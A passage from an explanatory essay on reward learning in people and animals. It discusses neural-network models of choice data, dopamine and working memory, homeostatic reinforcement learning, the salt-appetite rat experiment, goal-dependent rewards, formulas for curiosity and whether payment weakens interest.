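Collins compared models she had written herself, and a value learner she did not think of might have done better. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having artificial neural networks find the learning rule. They collected 617,871 choices from 862 people, who chose repeatedly among four options worth between 1 and 100 points. Each option's worth drifted over time, so people had to keep learning.

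The best conventional model the researchers found stores one value per option and moves that value towards each new reward. It lets unused values fade and includes a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. The researchers then replaced its fixed formulas with neural networks, which can learn almost any formula from the data, and gradually gave the networks more information. They trained every model on 80 per cent of the participants and tested it on 86 others. Guessing would predict 25 per cent of choices correctly.

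| Model | What determines an option's new value | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional model | Its old value and the latest reward, by a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| Flexible formula | Its old value and the latest reward, by any formula | 60.8% |
| Flexible formula with context | The latest reward and the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Separate memory | The latest reward and a memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
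| Unrestricted network | No separate value; all past choices and rewards can affect the next choice | 68.3% |

The flexible formula did not reliably improve on the conventional one, and the network learned nearly the same formula. So the conventional model's weakness was that it used a single number per option both to remember the past and to guide the next choice, not how it updated its values. Once the researchers separated these two roles, the model predicted people's choices as well as an unrestricted network did.

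In the model with a separate memory, the old value of an option plays no part in calculating the new one. The network converts the latest reward directly into a value, in a way that depends on its memory. Some parts of the memory tracked the last few rewards, and others tracked the whole history. The same number of points could therefore produce very different values, depending on what had come before, and the influence of earlier rewards could last for dozens of trials.

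Even without a network, it is possible to see that people's choices also contradicted running averages. Suppose one person picks the same option twice and gets 80 points and then 70, while another gets 60 and then 70. If both start with a value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, the first person ends with 67.5 and the second with 62.5. A running average therefore makes the first person more likely to choose the option again. In the experiment, however, people were more likely to stay when their rewards had risen, as if they expected the rise to continue. They also stayed with one option for longer than the conventional model did, and more often tried all four options in turn.

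These results are evidence against the idea that people keep a single running reward prediction for each option, but not against values in general, since the winning model still calculates a value for each option before each choice. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted one model to everyone. A flexible network can partly adjust to the kind of person whose choices it is predicting. This may explain some of its advantage, although their additional checks suggest that it does not explain the main result.

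Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, reanalysed these choices using a system that writes and simplifies short programs. Their preprint, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, describes a model in which the latest reward replaces the chosen option's value, while the values of the other three options drift towards an average of recent rewards. Under this model, a high reward on the last trial encourages people to stay with their choice, but high rewards before that encourage them to switch, because they raise only the values of the other options. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data. So people may keep a running average after all, but of rewards in general rather than of each option's rewards.

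### Evidence for slow value learning

The best evidence for stored values comes from tests given after working memory has faded. *How Working Memory and Reinforcement Learning Interact When Avoiding Punishment* (Hitchcock, Kim and Frank, 2025) describes a paradox in earlier experiments with the picture task. People learn the correct keys faster for small sets of pictures, but in a later surprise test they remember the keys better for those from large sets.

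Slow value learning explains this paradox. When working memory already predicts that a key will be correct, the reward produces little prediction error, so the slow system learns little. Collins (2017) drew a similar conclusion from a brain-imaging version of the task, in which working memory appeared to interfere with reward prediction errors. Her later model has more trouble with the paradox, because people press the correct key more often when there are only a few pictures, which should give them stronger habits and better retention. The model would need a further reason for habits to form less well when people rely on working memory.

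The paradox is not equally strong in everyone. Hitchcock and colleagues gave 275 people a version of the task in which one key won points, one did nothing and one lost points. In a surprise test halfway through, people who had relied on working memory seemed to have learned less durably, but this was no longer evident by the final test, and in some people working memory improved retention. People avoided the losing key during learning but were poor at avoiding it in the surprise tests. The researchers conclude that the slow reward system retains little about punishment, but a habit process that ignored outcomes could produce much the same result.

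Other researchers still include slow value learning in their models. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, a study of how people learn when their goals determine what counts as success, modelled learning with a gradually updated value and a habit that ignored outcomes. Every block in the experiment had the same number of pictures, so the researchers could not separate working memory from value learning. They expected the value component to include some of both.

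#### The methylphenidate study

If dopamine drives slow value learning, a drug that raises dopamine might strengthen it. Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, with 100 healthy adults and sets of two to five pictures. In separate sessions, each person was due to take a placebo, 20 mg of methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and 400 mg of sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was given in each session. A brain scan measured how fast each person's striatum made dopamine.

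People were more accurate on methylphenidate than on placebo, and each correct answer improved their later accuracy more. The researchers interpret this as faster reward learning. Their fitted model gives weaker support for that interpretation, because the drug did not reliably raise the slow learning rate across the whole group. It seemed to do so in people who made dopamine quickly, but that effect was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several parameters. The model also had no habit component. A drug that strengthened habits could steepen the learning curve in the same way, because people who are mostly right would mostly repeat correct answers.

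After the learning phase, people had to say which of two pictures had earned them more points. They did better than chance, especially when the difference was large. A habit process keeps no direct record of points, and each picture had appeared equally often, so this suggests people stored something about reward. They might also have judged by how sure they were of the right key. They tended to underrate pictures from larger sets, which had taken more mental effort to learn, and methylphenidate reduced this tendency.

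The fitted slow learning rates were between 0 and 0.04. A model without working memory would have needed rates at least ten times larger to match how fast people learned. Dolan (2025), in *Dopamine’s role in learning may be broader than previously thought*, quotes Westbrook as finding it "shocking" how little this kind of learning contributed. But a small learning rate can still noticeably affect choices, because the model greatly magnifies differences in value. At a rate of 0.01, five correct answers raise a key's value only from 0.33 to 0.37, but the slow component alone would then lead to that key being chosen 72 per cent of the time.

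#### The limits of short tasks

These experiments give slow learning little time to develop. According to *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, one version of the picture task took 15 to 25 minutes and used ten sets of pictures. People had only a few minutes with each set, and the right answer never changed, so it made sense to rely on memory. A child who practises the piano for seven years has far more time to learn what practising is worth, and cannot hold all those practice sessions in working memory.

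The four-option task used by Eckstein and colleagues also favoured recent information. Payouts varied randomly by only about 4 points around each option's current worth, so an option's latest payout was a good guide to its next. People might average past outcomes more where single outcomes are less reliable. Participants received a flat hourly wage with no bonus for points, so the results may not apply to food, pain or other outcomes that matter more.

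### Six researchers' estimates

In January 2026, at the end of a series of debates at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley, six researchers guessed how much of the behaviour of people and other animals standard reinforcement learning explains. Sensorimotor AI published a summary of their answers. Eli Sennesh and Fritz Sommer said 10 per cent, and Niels Leadholm said 20. Adam Lowet, who had defended reinforcement learning in the series, said roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Collins gave the same range but warned that engineers, psychologists and neuroscientists mean somewhat different things by "reinforcement learning".

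These numbers are opinions, because nobody has measured the quantity itself. One of Lowet's reasons was that the basal ganglia, the group of brain structures most associated with reinforcement learning, make up only 1.5 per cent of the brain's volume. But size is a poor guide to influence, since a small structure can affect what the rest of the brain does. He also pointed out that much of life is not practice, and that people are sometimes just walking. The question covered walking, seeing and reading as well as learning from feedback, so even if a low answer is right, stored values could matter a great deal when people learn by trial and error.

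Tom Ringstrom gave the highest estimate, 20 to 30 per cent, but he thought reinforcement learning had no chance of explaining how someone decides to move to a new city and start a new career.

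## How bodily needs decide what is rewarding

In the experiments with pictures and points, the researchers decided what would count as a reward. Outside the laboratory nobody does this, so the brain has to work out which sensations count as rewards. Juechems and Summerfield call this problem the reward paradox.

Some things may be rewarding because evolution built in reactions that make some sensations pleasant and others unpleasant. Juechems and Summerfield accept that such reactions exist for basic needs. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, signals needs such as hunger to the systems that respond to reward, including dopamine cells. But fixed reactions to sensations don't fully explain what is rewarding, because the same thing can vary in value. A hamburger is worth a lot to a hungry person, less to the same person before an exam, and little or nothing to a committed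 vegetarian.

A theorist could treat hunger as part of a person's situation, like the weather, so that the person learns one value for hamburgers when hungry and another when full. Juechems and Summerfield think this approach is harder to defend for moods and moral convictions. It also implies that people can't know what a hamburger is worth in a new bodily state until they have eaten one in that state.

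### Reward as a fall in need

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that things are rewarding because they meet bodily needs. The body has set points for quantities such as water, warmth and blood sugar, which are the levels an animal acts to restore. When a level departs from its set point, the animal feels an uncomfortable urge, or drive, and whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. Drive reduction was psychology's dominant theory of motivation for about two decades.

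Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a formula. They treat the body's state as a point in a space with one dimension for each need. The drive, D, is the distance from that point to the set point, and the reward is the amount by which an outcome shortens the distance. With two needs and ordinary straight-line distance:

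D = √(food deficit² + water deficit²)

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a woman has a food deficit of 1 and a water deficit of 3. Her drive is √(1 + 9), or 3.162. One unit of water lowers the water deficit to 2 and the drive to √5, or 2.236, so the water's reward is 0.93. One unit of food removes her hunger but lowers the drive only to 3, so the food's reward is 0.16.

| Food deficit | Water deficit | Worth of one unit of water | Worth of one unit of food |
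|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The water and food are the same in every row, and only the state of her body changes. When she has no deficit, another unit of water takes her past the set point, so its value is negative. Squaring the deficits matters because if the formula simply added them, a unit of water would be worth as much as a unit of food until one of the needs was met.

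The formula also describes how needs compete. If the thirsty woman weren't hungry, the first unit of water would be worth 1 instead of 0.93. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. If she keeps drinking without eating, the value of each unit falls, from 0.93 for the first to 0.82 for the second and 0.41 for the third. With only one need, the square and the square root cancel out, so every unit is worth the same until the thirst is gone. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this in their general version by raising the deficits to a higher power than the root they take afterwards.

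Because later units are worth less, the formula favours safe options. With a food deficit of 1 and a water deficit of 2, one certain unit of water is worth 0.82, while an even chance of two units or none is worth only 0.62 on average. This fits much cautious behaviour, but Juechems and Summerfield describe birds that take risks when feeding at dusk because they need enough energy to survive a cold night. Juechems and Summerfield treat that level of energy as the bird's set point. Even with this set point, the formula would still favour a safe meal that was too small to keep the bird alive, so it would need a different shape in such cases.

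#### Maximising reward and staying healthy

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is a proof that a learner who maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is then:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

= D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

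The learner cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it can increase the total only by reducing the sum of later drives. The same behaviour therefore maximises reward and minimises deviation.

The proof requires the discount factor, γ, to be less than 1. Without discounting, all the changes between the start and the end cancel out, and an animal that nearly died of thirst before drinking would score the same as one that drank at once. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

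#### Cues, preparation and taste

Hull's original theory had trouble explaining why money is rewarding, since receiving money reduces no bodily need. The modern version uses the fall in drive as the reward, r, in the prediction-error rules. Value can then spread from a meal to anything that predicts the meal, such as money, just as it spread from juice to a tone.

The same mechanism can make an animal act before it has a need. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The fall in temperature was clear on the first day but gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated learners using the set-point formula acquired the same response,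 because warming up early reduced the total deviation.

Food and water take time to correct a deficit, yet dopamine cells respond to an unexpected drop of juice almost immediately. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much food or drink will reduce the deficit. This would explain why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to peck a key for water when it came by mouth, but not when the same amount went straight into the stomach through a tube. In other tests, the animals stopped seeking water once they had received enough in total, whichever way it arrived. So taste seems to be needed for learning the action but not for ending thirst.

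### The salt experiment

If an animal learns values only from past outcomes, it should keep avoiding something that has always been disgusting. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. When a metal lever slid out of the wall with its own sound, a tube squirted a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall when the salt lever appeared.

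After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the effects of a severe salt shortage, which these rats had never experienced. The researchers then presented the levers without any solution. The first time the rats saw the salt lever, they went straight to it, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Most also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something pleasant.

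A stored value could not have changed so quickly. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an outcome worth −1, fifty pairings would bring the lever's value to −0.99. The drugs changed the rat's body, but the rat had not tasted the salt again, so there was no prediction error and the lever's value would still be −0.99 when the lever next appeared. Even if the salt solution were now worth +1, the rat would have to taste it seven times before the lever's value rose above zero.

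Storing a separate value for each bodily state would not explain the rats' behaviour either, because they had never been short of salt before. Planning by recalling how good the salt solution had been would also fail to explain it, because the rats could remember only disgust. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered that the lever predicted an intense taste of salt, and that their brains recalculated the value of that taste in the new bodily state.

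The set-point formula can produce this result only if the brain applies it at the moment of choice. Keramati and Gutkin describe one learner that stores the reductions in drive it has experienced. Like any other learner with stored values, it would have avoided the salt lever. Another of their learners predicts what an outcome will contain and compares that with its present needs. Given a memory of salt and a large salt deficit, it would find the lever attractive at once.

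Robinson and Berridge prefer a different formula, in which the brain adds a term for the current bodily state to the learned value. The term is zero when the animal's body is in the same state as during learning, and it grows with the appetite for salt. If the learned value is −1 and the term is 2, the lever's attractiveness becomes +1. Keramati and Gutkin object that formulas of this type cannot explain why the rats warmed themselves before the alcohol arrived, because their temperature was still normal when the cue appeared. Juechems and Summerfield add that this approach does not specify how an animal chooses between several appetites.

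The rats later tasted the solution again, while still short of salt, and showed signs of liking it. Five days after the first test, when their salt levels were back to normal, they had partly returned to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted such strong salt in the meantime. Their last experiences of it had been good, so a stored value should have risen. The return was only partial, so those good experiences may have left some trace.

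Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that rats do not always adjust this fast. In earlier experiments, rats newly short of salt did not repeat actions that had once produced it until they had tasted salt again in that state. The researchers suggest that the lever worked because it was a distinctive cue for the taste, whereas an action may depend more on remembering how good its result was. So a need can immediately change how attractive a cue is, but an animal may sometimes have to experience a result while in need before it changes what it deliberately works for. People do not have to taste water again each time they become thirsty, because they have been thirsty before.

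### How several needs lead to one choice

Someone who is hungry, thirsty and cold usually has to deal with one need first. If her brain values every option on a single scale, the "common currency" that neuroeconomists propose, she can take the option with the highest value.

Much of the evidence for a common currency comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Juechems and Summerfield cite recordings of single orbitofrontal cells that respond to the value of an offered drink, regardless of its taste. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) conclude in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that the region also helps compare the options. Researchers have repeatedly found signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex that match an option's value at the time of choice.

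Harris, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Construction of Stimulus Values in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people judged appealing and unappealing foods. Activity related to value appeared first towards the back of the head, 150 to 250 milliseconds after the food appeared, and had moved to the front by 700 to 800 milliseconds. A rough estimate of where this activity came from suggested a shift from brain areas for perception and memory to areas that represent value. This is consistent with the brain assembling a value when it needs one, but it doesn't show that bodily needs contribute to that value.

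Juechems and Summerfield, who favour separate scales for separate needs, point out that most experiments test their view poorly, because people make a series of unrelated choices while their needs stay about the same. When a monkey works for water, the researcher normally ends the session once the monkey has drunk enough. While the monkey is thirsty and only water is on offer, the amount of water it gets and the fall in its drive to drink are practically the same number. A theory that treats reward as the amount of water therefore predicts the same behaviour and brain signals as one that treats it as the fall in drive.

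Finding a single value signal does not distinguish the set-point account from the neuroeconomic one, because both can give each option a single value. The set-point formula calculates that value from separate deficits, and a neuroeconomist can let the value of water depend on thirst. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether the brain tracks each need separately and combines them only when it has to choose. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024) find that signals of value and signals about the current task occupy overlapping parts of the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so these regions probably do more than assign a value to each option.

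Separate needs imply a preference for mixtures. With a food deficit of 3 and a water deficit of 3, one unit of each is worth 1.41, while two units of water are worth only 1.08. Juechems and Summerfield report that in early conditioning experiments, animals valued a cue paired with both food and water more than a similar cue paired with only one. They see a parallel in shopping, where people tend to choose the compromise between a cheap, poor product and an expensive, good one. That parallel is looser, since a shopper may pick the middle option just because it is easy to justify.

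A brain that works with set points also has to keep track of what it already has. In one gambling study, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex followed people's accumulated winnings, though the researchers never displayed the total or asked anyone to work it out. People didn't need the total to choose well, because each gamble was independent and the best choice was always the one with the highest expected payout.

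#### The virtual zoo

Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, in *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, tested how people balance two things. Participants lay in a brain scanner and managed a series of virtual zoos that each started empty. On every trial they chose between offers of different numbers of lions and elephants. Their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Adding a lion would raise that to three, but adding more elephants would not change it.

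People's choices depended about equally on how many animals were on offer and on which animal they were short of. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked the imbalance between lions and elephants. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice corrected that imbalance, not the total number of animals the person received. Other researchers had found the supposed common currency in this region, but in this task its signal resembled the reduction in distance from a set point.

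However, the game rewarded balance, so someone who cared only about money would also have tried to keep the two numbers equal. A choice that reduced the imbalance usually raised the payout, so the signal could have reflected the money the choice would add. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that converting both animals into money limits what the experiment can show. A stronger test would use two needs that people cannot exchange for each other, such as hunger and thirst, and let both change during the session.

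### Saccharin and second helpings

Psychologists lost confidence in drive reduction partly because animals seek things they do not need. Hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no calories. They also keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs. Juechems and Summerfield concede that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as taking another bite of dessert when full or staying at a party after doing one's social duty.

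Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain wrongly estimates that saccharin will reduce hunger, because sweetness normally means energy. Whether this explanation works depends on where the estimate comes from. If animals learn it, saccharin should lose its appeal once they have stayed hungry after drinking it enough times. If evolution fixed it, the appeal could last, but the animal would then be following a built-in sign of food and could keep choosing sweet things that did nothing for its body. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their proof holds only when the estimates are right on average.

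A false estimate cannot explain why someone who is full takes dessert, since even a correct estimate of its calories should put her off. For very tasty foods, Keramati and Gutkin therefore add a bonus, T, that does not depend on need:

reward = D(before) − D(after) + T

In the earlier example, a unit of food was worth −1 to someone with no deficit. With a bonus of 1.5, it is worth 0.5, so she eats it. In their simulations, a hungry learner with ordinary food stopped at its set point, while one with very tasty food ate more and settled above it. They show that, in a simple case, adding the bonus is equivalent to raising the set point or making the learner act hungrier than it is.

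#### Closeness to set points as the one reward

The set-point theory seems to support the claim that no particular reward is always the one people maximise, because food, water and warmth all lose their value once the need for them is met. But if the theory's formula is right, people do always maximise one thing, closeness to their set points.

The mathematics supports this reply, because for fixed set points and a fixed way of combining needs, Keramati and Gutkin's learner has a single objective. That objective is also hard to cheat. A man might eat salted nuts to make his next drink more rewarding, but the added thirst counts as a loss. If the nuts raise his drive by 1 and the drink later lowers it by 1, he loses 1 now and gains only γ later, which is a net loss because γ is less than 1. Maximising closeness to the set points also differs from collecting money, because once he reaches them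 he can't get any closer and only needs to stay there.

The reply is much weaker as a description of real animals. An animal that overeats tasty food moves away from its bodily set point. It can be described as still maximising closeness only if one includes the bonus for taste or moves the set point to wherever the animal stops eating. Keramati and Gutkin based their theory on bodily stability to avoid defining reward as whatever animals seek and then explaining what they seek by its reward. A bonus chosen to fit how much the animal ate would make the theory circular again. Researchers would learn more by measuring the pleasure of the taste separately and using it to predict how much the animal would eat.

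Some of the theory's other predictions would make it easier to refute. Keramati and Gutkin expect a very large portion to be worth less than a moderate one if it takes the animal far past its set point. Simpler theories, which multiply the size of a reward by the level of need, imply that more is always better. Keramati and Gutkin also expect an animal that must accept one helpful and one harmful outcome to take the helpful one first. If the same set points and the same way of combining needs predicted animals' behaviour in all such tests, their brains might well be maximising closeness to those set points, even though a thirsty person aims at a drink rather than at that closeness.

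Even then, the theory would cover only rewards that the body regulates. Juechems and Summerfield extend it to learned goals, such as becoming a lawyer, but Keramati and Gutkin regard social rewards and the appeal of new things as an unsolved problem. They also mention parents who give up their own bodily stability for their children.

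## How goals and curiosity create rewards

Finishing a crossword meets no bodily need, but someone who has set out to finish one still enjoys writing in the last word. If she had never taken up the puzzle, the same letters in the same squares would mean nothing to her. By adopting a goal, she has turned a neutral event into a reward. In symbols:

R(s) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise

Here s is her situation and g is the situation she has chosen as her goal. If she changes g, a different situation becomes rewarding, even though nothing outside her has changed.

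### Learning from arbitrary successes

Researchers can test whether goals create rewards by giving people feedback that had no value before the experiment. *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) found that people could learn by trial and error from new images in place of rewards, and that the images produced reward-like signals in the brain.

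*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* describes several experiments in which students learned which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled the goal and the other a non-goal, and the correct key made the goal image appear. The students learned from the images, but less well than from points, even when the pair of images stayed the same for a whole block.

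In the first experiment, with 54 people, accuracy fell further as the number of image pairs in a block rose from one to four, even though every trial began by showing the pair that mattered, so nobody had to remember the others. People were about as good at "collecting" goal images with a separate key as at collecting points, so they had not simply lost track of the goal.

The researchers propose that people try to form a simple rule for recognising success. Until they have one, checking each outcome takes up working memory that they need for learning the keys. In a second experiment, 51 people saw coloured shapes instead of abstract images. In some blocks a single feature identified all the goals, such as being filled in, while in others people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. People learned the keys better when one feature was enough, even though they saw each goal equally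 often in both kinds of block.

The computer models that fitted best gave each kind of block its own learning rate, and the researchers concluded that goals mainly impair how people update their expectations, not how they choose. These learning rates partly reflect working memory, so they do not show that goal images change a stored reward value. But in another experiment, where the goal images stayed the same throughout, people eventually learned from them about as efficiently as from points. They had no preference between the goal and non-goal images at the start, but came to prefer the goal images.

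A harder test is to make people pursue an outcome that normally means failure. In *When 0 is good*, Pan, Molinaro and Collins told 90 people to treat "+1" as success in some blocks and "+0" in others. With two pictures to learn, people were right 90 per cent of the time when the goal was "+1" and 83 per cent when it was "+0". With six pictures, the figures were 75 and 71 per cent. The gap between the two goals narrowed during each block.

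As in Collins's earlier work, a model of working memory and habit fitted the data better than one with stored reward values. The learning rate for habits was about the same for both goals, as expected of a process that largely ignores outcomes. People forgot no faster when pursuing zeros, but they relied less on working memory, perhaps because keeping such a strange goal in mind took up some of it. So in this task a goal seems to affect learning mainly through working memory.

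Goals can also outweigh rewards that people already care about. In most studies of choice, people try to pick the best option, so researchers can't tell whether a brain signal reflects an option's reward or how well it fits the goal. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. Fit with the goal then explained both choices and brain activity better than reward did. This weakens some of the evidence for a common currency of value, though brain activity also showed separate signals of expected reward.

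### Why the same payoff varies in value

A runner's satisfaction with a marathon depends on the time she was hoping for. Molinaro and Collins (2023) generalise from such cases in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, defining reward as a signal of how well someone is doing relative to their current goal. Finishing a crossword fits this definition, and so does hunger if the goal is to restore a set point.

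The same psychologists turned the idea into a formula. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, assume that people in a choice experiment want to pick the best option available:

reward = ω × G + (1 − ω) × payoff

G is 1 if the person got the best outcome on offer and 0 if not. The weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, sets how much reaching the goal counts compared with the payoff. In this version, G is 0 even for a near miss, so it measures success more than progress.

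They tested the formula on 50 people who learned about two sets of three symbols. Each set had a symbol worth about 14 points, one worth about 50 and one worth about 86. Sometimes all three symbols in a set were on offer, and sometimes only two. The middle symbol also appeared 20 times against the low one in the first set, and 20 times against the high one in the second.

If ω is 0.5 and 50 points count as a payoff of 0.5, the middle symbol brings a reward of 0.75 when it is the best on offer and 0.25 when it isn't. In the first set it was the best on offer half the time, so its average reward is 0.5. In the second set it was never the best, so its average is 0.25.

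People preferred the first middle symbol, choosing it 76 per cent of the time when they later had to pick between the two. They also estimated that it was worth 56 points and the other 39, although they had seen both give about 50 throughout. A second group of 55 people showed the same pattern.

The main rival theory, range adaptation, holds that people rescale each payoff by the lowest and highest payoffs in its context. Both middle symbols would then be worth (50 − 14) ÷ (86 − 14), or 0.5, and people should have no preference between them. But people may have treated each pair of symbols as a separate context, in which case range adaptation predicts the same preference as the goal formula. To make that less likely, Molinaro and Collins ran a control study that kept the unavailable symbol and its payoff on the screen, and people still showed the preference.

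The formula also explains some poor choices. In an earlier experiment, 800 people first saw options in pairs. One option gave 10 points a quarter of the time, but it was paired with an option that gave 10 points three-quarters of the time. Another gave only 1 point three-quarters of the time, but it was the better of its pair. When a later test put these two options together, people chose the first only 42 per cent of the time, although it was worth 2.5 points on average and the second only 0.75. They seem to have learned which option usually meant success, and this misled them once the alternatives changed.

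Range adaptation fitted slightly better overall in a smaller data set of 60 people, and people may well use both methods. The researchers also assumed the goal instead of measuring it. Some participants may have cared more about finishing quickly than about picking the best symbol.

### Rewards for information

People also look for information that nobody has asked them to find. The term "intrinsic reward" goes back to research on monkeys that spent long periods solving puzzles without being given food. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) explains the idea with two students doing the same maths homework. One does it because it is interesting (intrinsic motivation), and the other does it for a good grade (extrinsic motivation).

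Curiosity is hard to explain partly because people also seek information that doesn't help them get other rewards. In 2016, the psychologist Daniel Bennett and colleagues found that people would give up part of their winnings to find out early whether they had won a lottery, even though knowing could not change the result. Pigeons can give up an even larger share of their reward. In a 1974 experiment that Gershman describes, they could choose an option that always led to food or one that led to food only half the time but showed a coloured light that revealed in advance whether food was coming. The pigeons preferred the second option, even though it gave them half as much food. When the lights revealed nothing, they strongly preferred the first.

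#### Three formulas for curiosity

Theorists have tried several ways of turning curiosity into a number. The simplest rewards novelty:

novelty = 1 ÷ √N

N is the number of times the person has been in the situation, including this time. The reward is 1 the first time and 0.5 the fourth.

Another formula rewards sensory prediction error, the difference between what a person perceives and what she expected:

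prediction error = (x − x̂)²

Here x is what she perceives and x̂ is what she predicted. Squaring the difference makes every error positive, so any surprise is rewarding, pleasant or not.

The third formula rewards learning progress, which is the amount by which her prediction error falls:

learning progress = earlier error − later error

Imagine a television that shows only random noise. Each dot is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, so the best prediction is always 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. Someone listening to a melody in the next room also starts with an error of 0.25, but her error halves each time she hears the melody.

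| Reward for | Noise, 1st time | Noise, 10th time | Melody, 1st time | Melody, 10th time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0002 |

Someone who maximised prediction error would listen to the noise for ever, because she could never learn to predict it. Designers of artificial learners met this problem in practice. Gershman reports that they concluded improvement in prediction is a better reward than the current size of the error, because rewarding the size of the error traps learners in the most unpredictable places. If learning progress is the reward, she never gets any from the noise, but she does get some from the melody until she knows it.

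Novelty avoids the trap only if she counts all noise as the same situation. If each new pattern of dots counts as a new situation, N is always 1 and she never loses interest in the noise. Learning progress is also hard to measure in practice, because errors vary by chance and a lucky run can look like improvement. A learner has to average over many attempts to tell the difference.

People seem to follow learning progress to some extent. According to Molinaro and Collins, people who can choose between learning tasks consider both how fast they are improving and how well they are doing. They avoid tasks that are trivial or impossible and move on to harder ones as they improve. But they also like novelty and uncertainty, so learning progress is probably only one part of human curiosity.

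None of these formulas explains why people sometimes avoid information. People at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test. A test result would be new and would reduce their uncertainty, so under all three formulas it would normally be attractive.

### Whether payment weakens interest

Offering people a reward for an activity they already enjoy can make them do it less later. In 1973, the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this with nursery-school children who already liked drawing. Some children agreed to draw in order to win a certificate. Others received the same certificate as a surprise, and a third group received nothing. A week or two later, when all the children could play freely, those who had drawn for the certificate spent only about half as much time drawing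 as the others.

A simple value learner would not behave like this. The certificate should raise the value of drawing, and when the certificates stop, the value should fall back to where it started, not below it. The goal-based explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that a child who had been drawing for fun took on the goal of winning a certificate, and once there was no certificate to win, drawing no longer achieved anything. Lepper and his colleagues thought the children had come to see drawing as something they did for an award. The certificate itself did not cause the drop, because the children who got it as a surprise kept drawing.

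Psychologists have argued for decades about how general this effect is. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled about a hundred experiments and concluded that rewards do not usually reduce interest. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They found that expected tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task, and objected that the earlier analysis had included dull tasks, where people had little interest to lose.

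The two sides disagreed more about the overall conclusion than about the details. Both found that an expected prize just for taking part can reduce interest, and neither found that praise generally does. In the 1999 analysis, praise increased the time that college students freely spent on a task but had no reliable effect on children. Most of the experiments were short, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of praise for piano practice.

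Molinaro and Collins doubt that researchers can draw a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. An amateur painter may paint for the sake of painting and also want a beautiful picture. They would rather ask which goals a person has. That question would suit the certificate experiment, where the result depended on whether the children had drawn in order to get the certificate.

### Gershman's subjective functions

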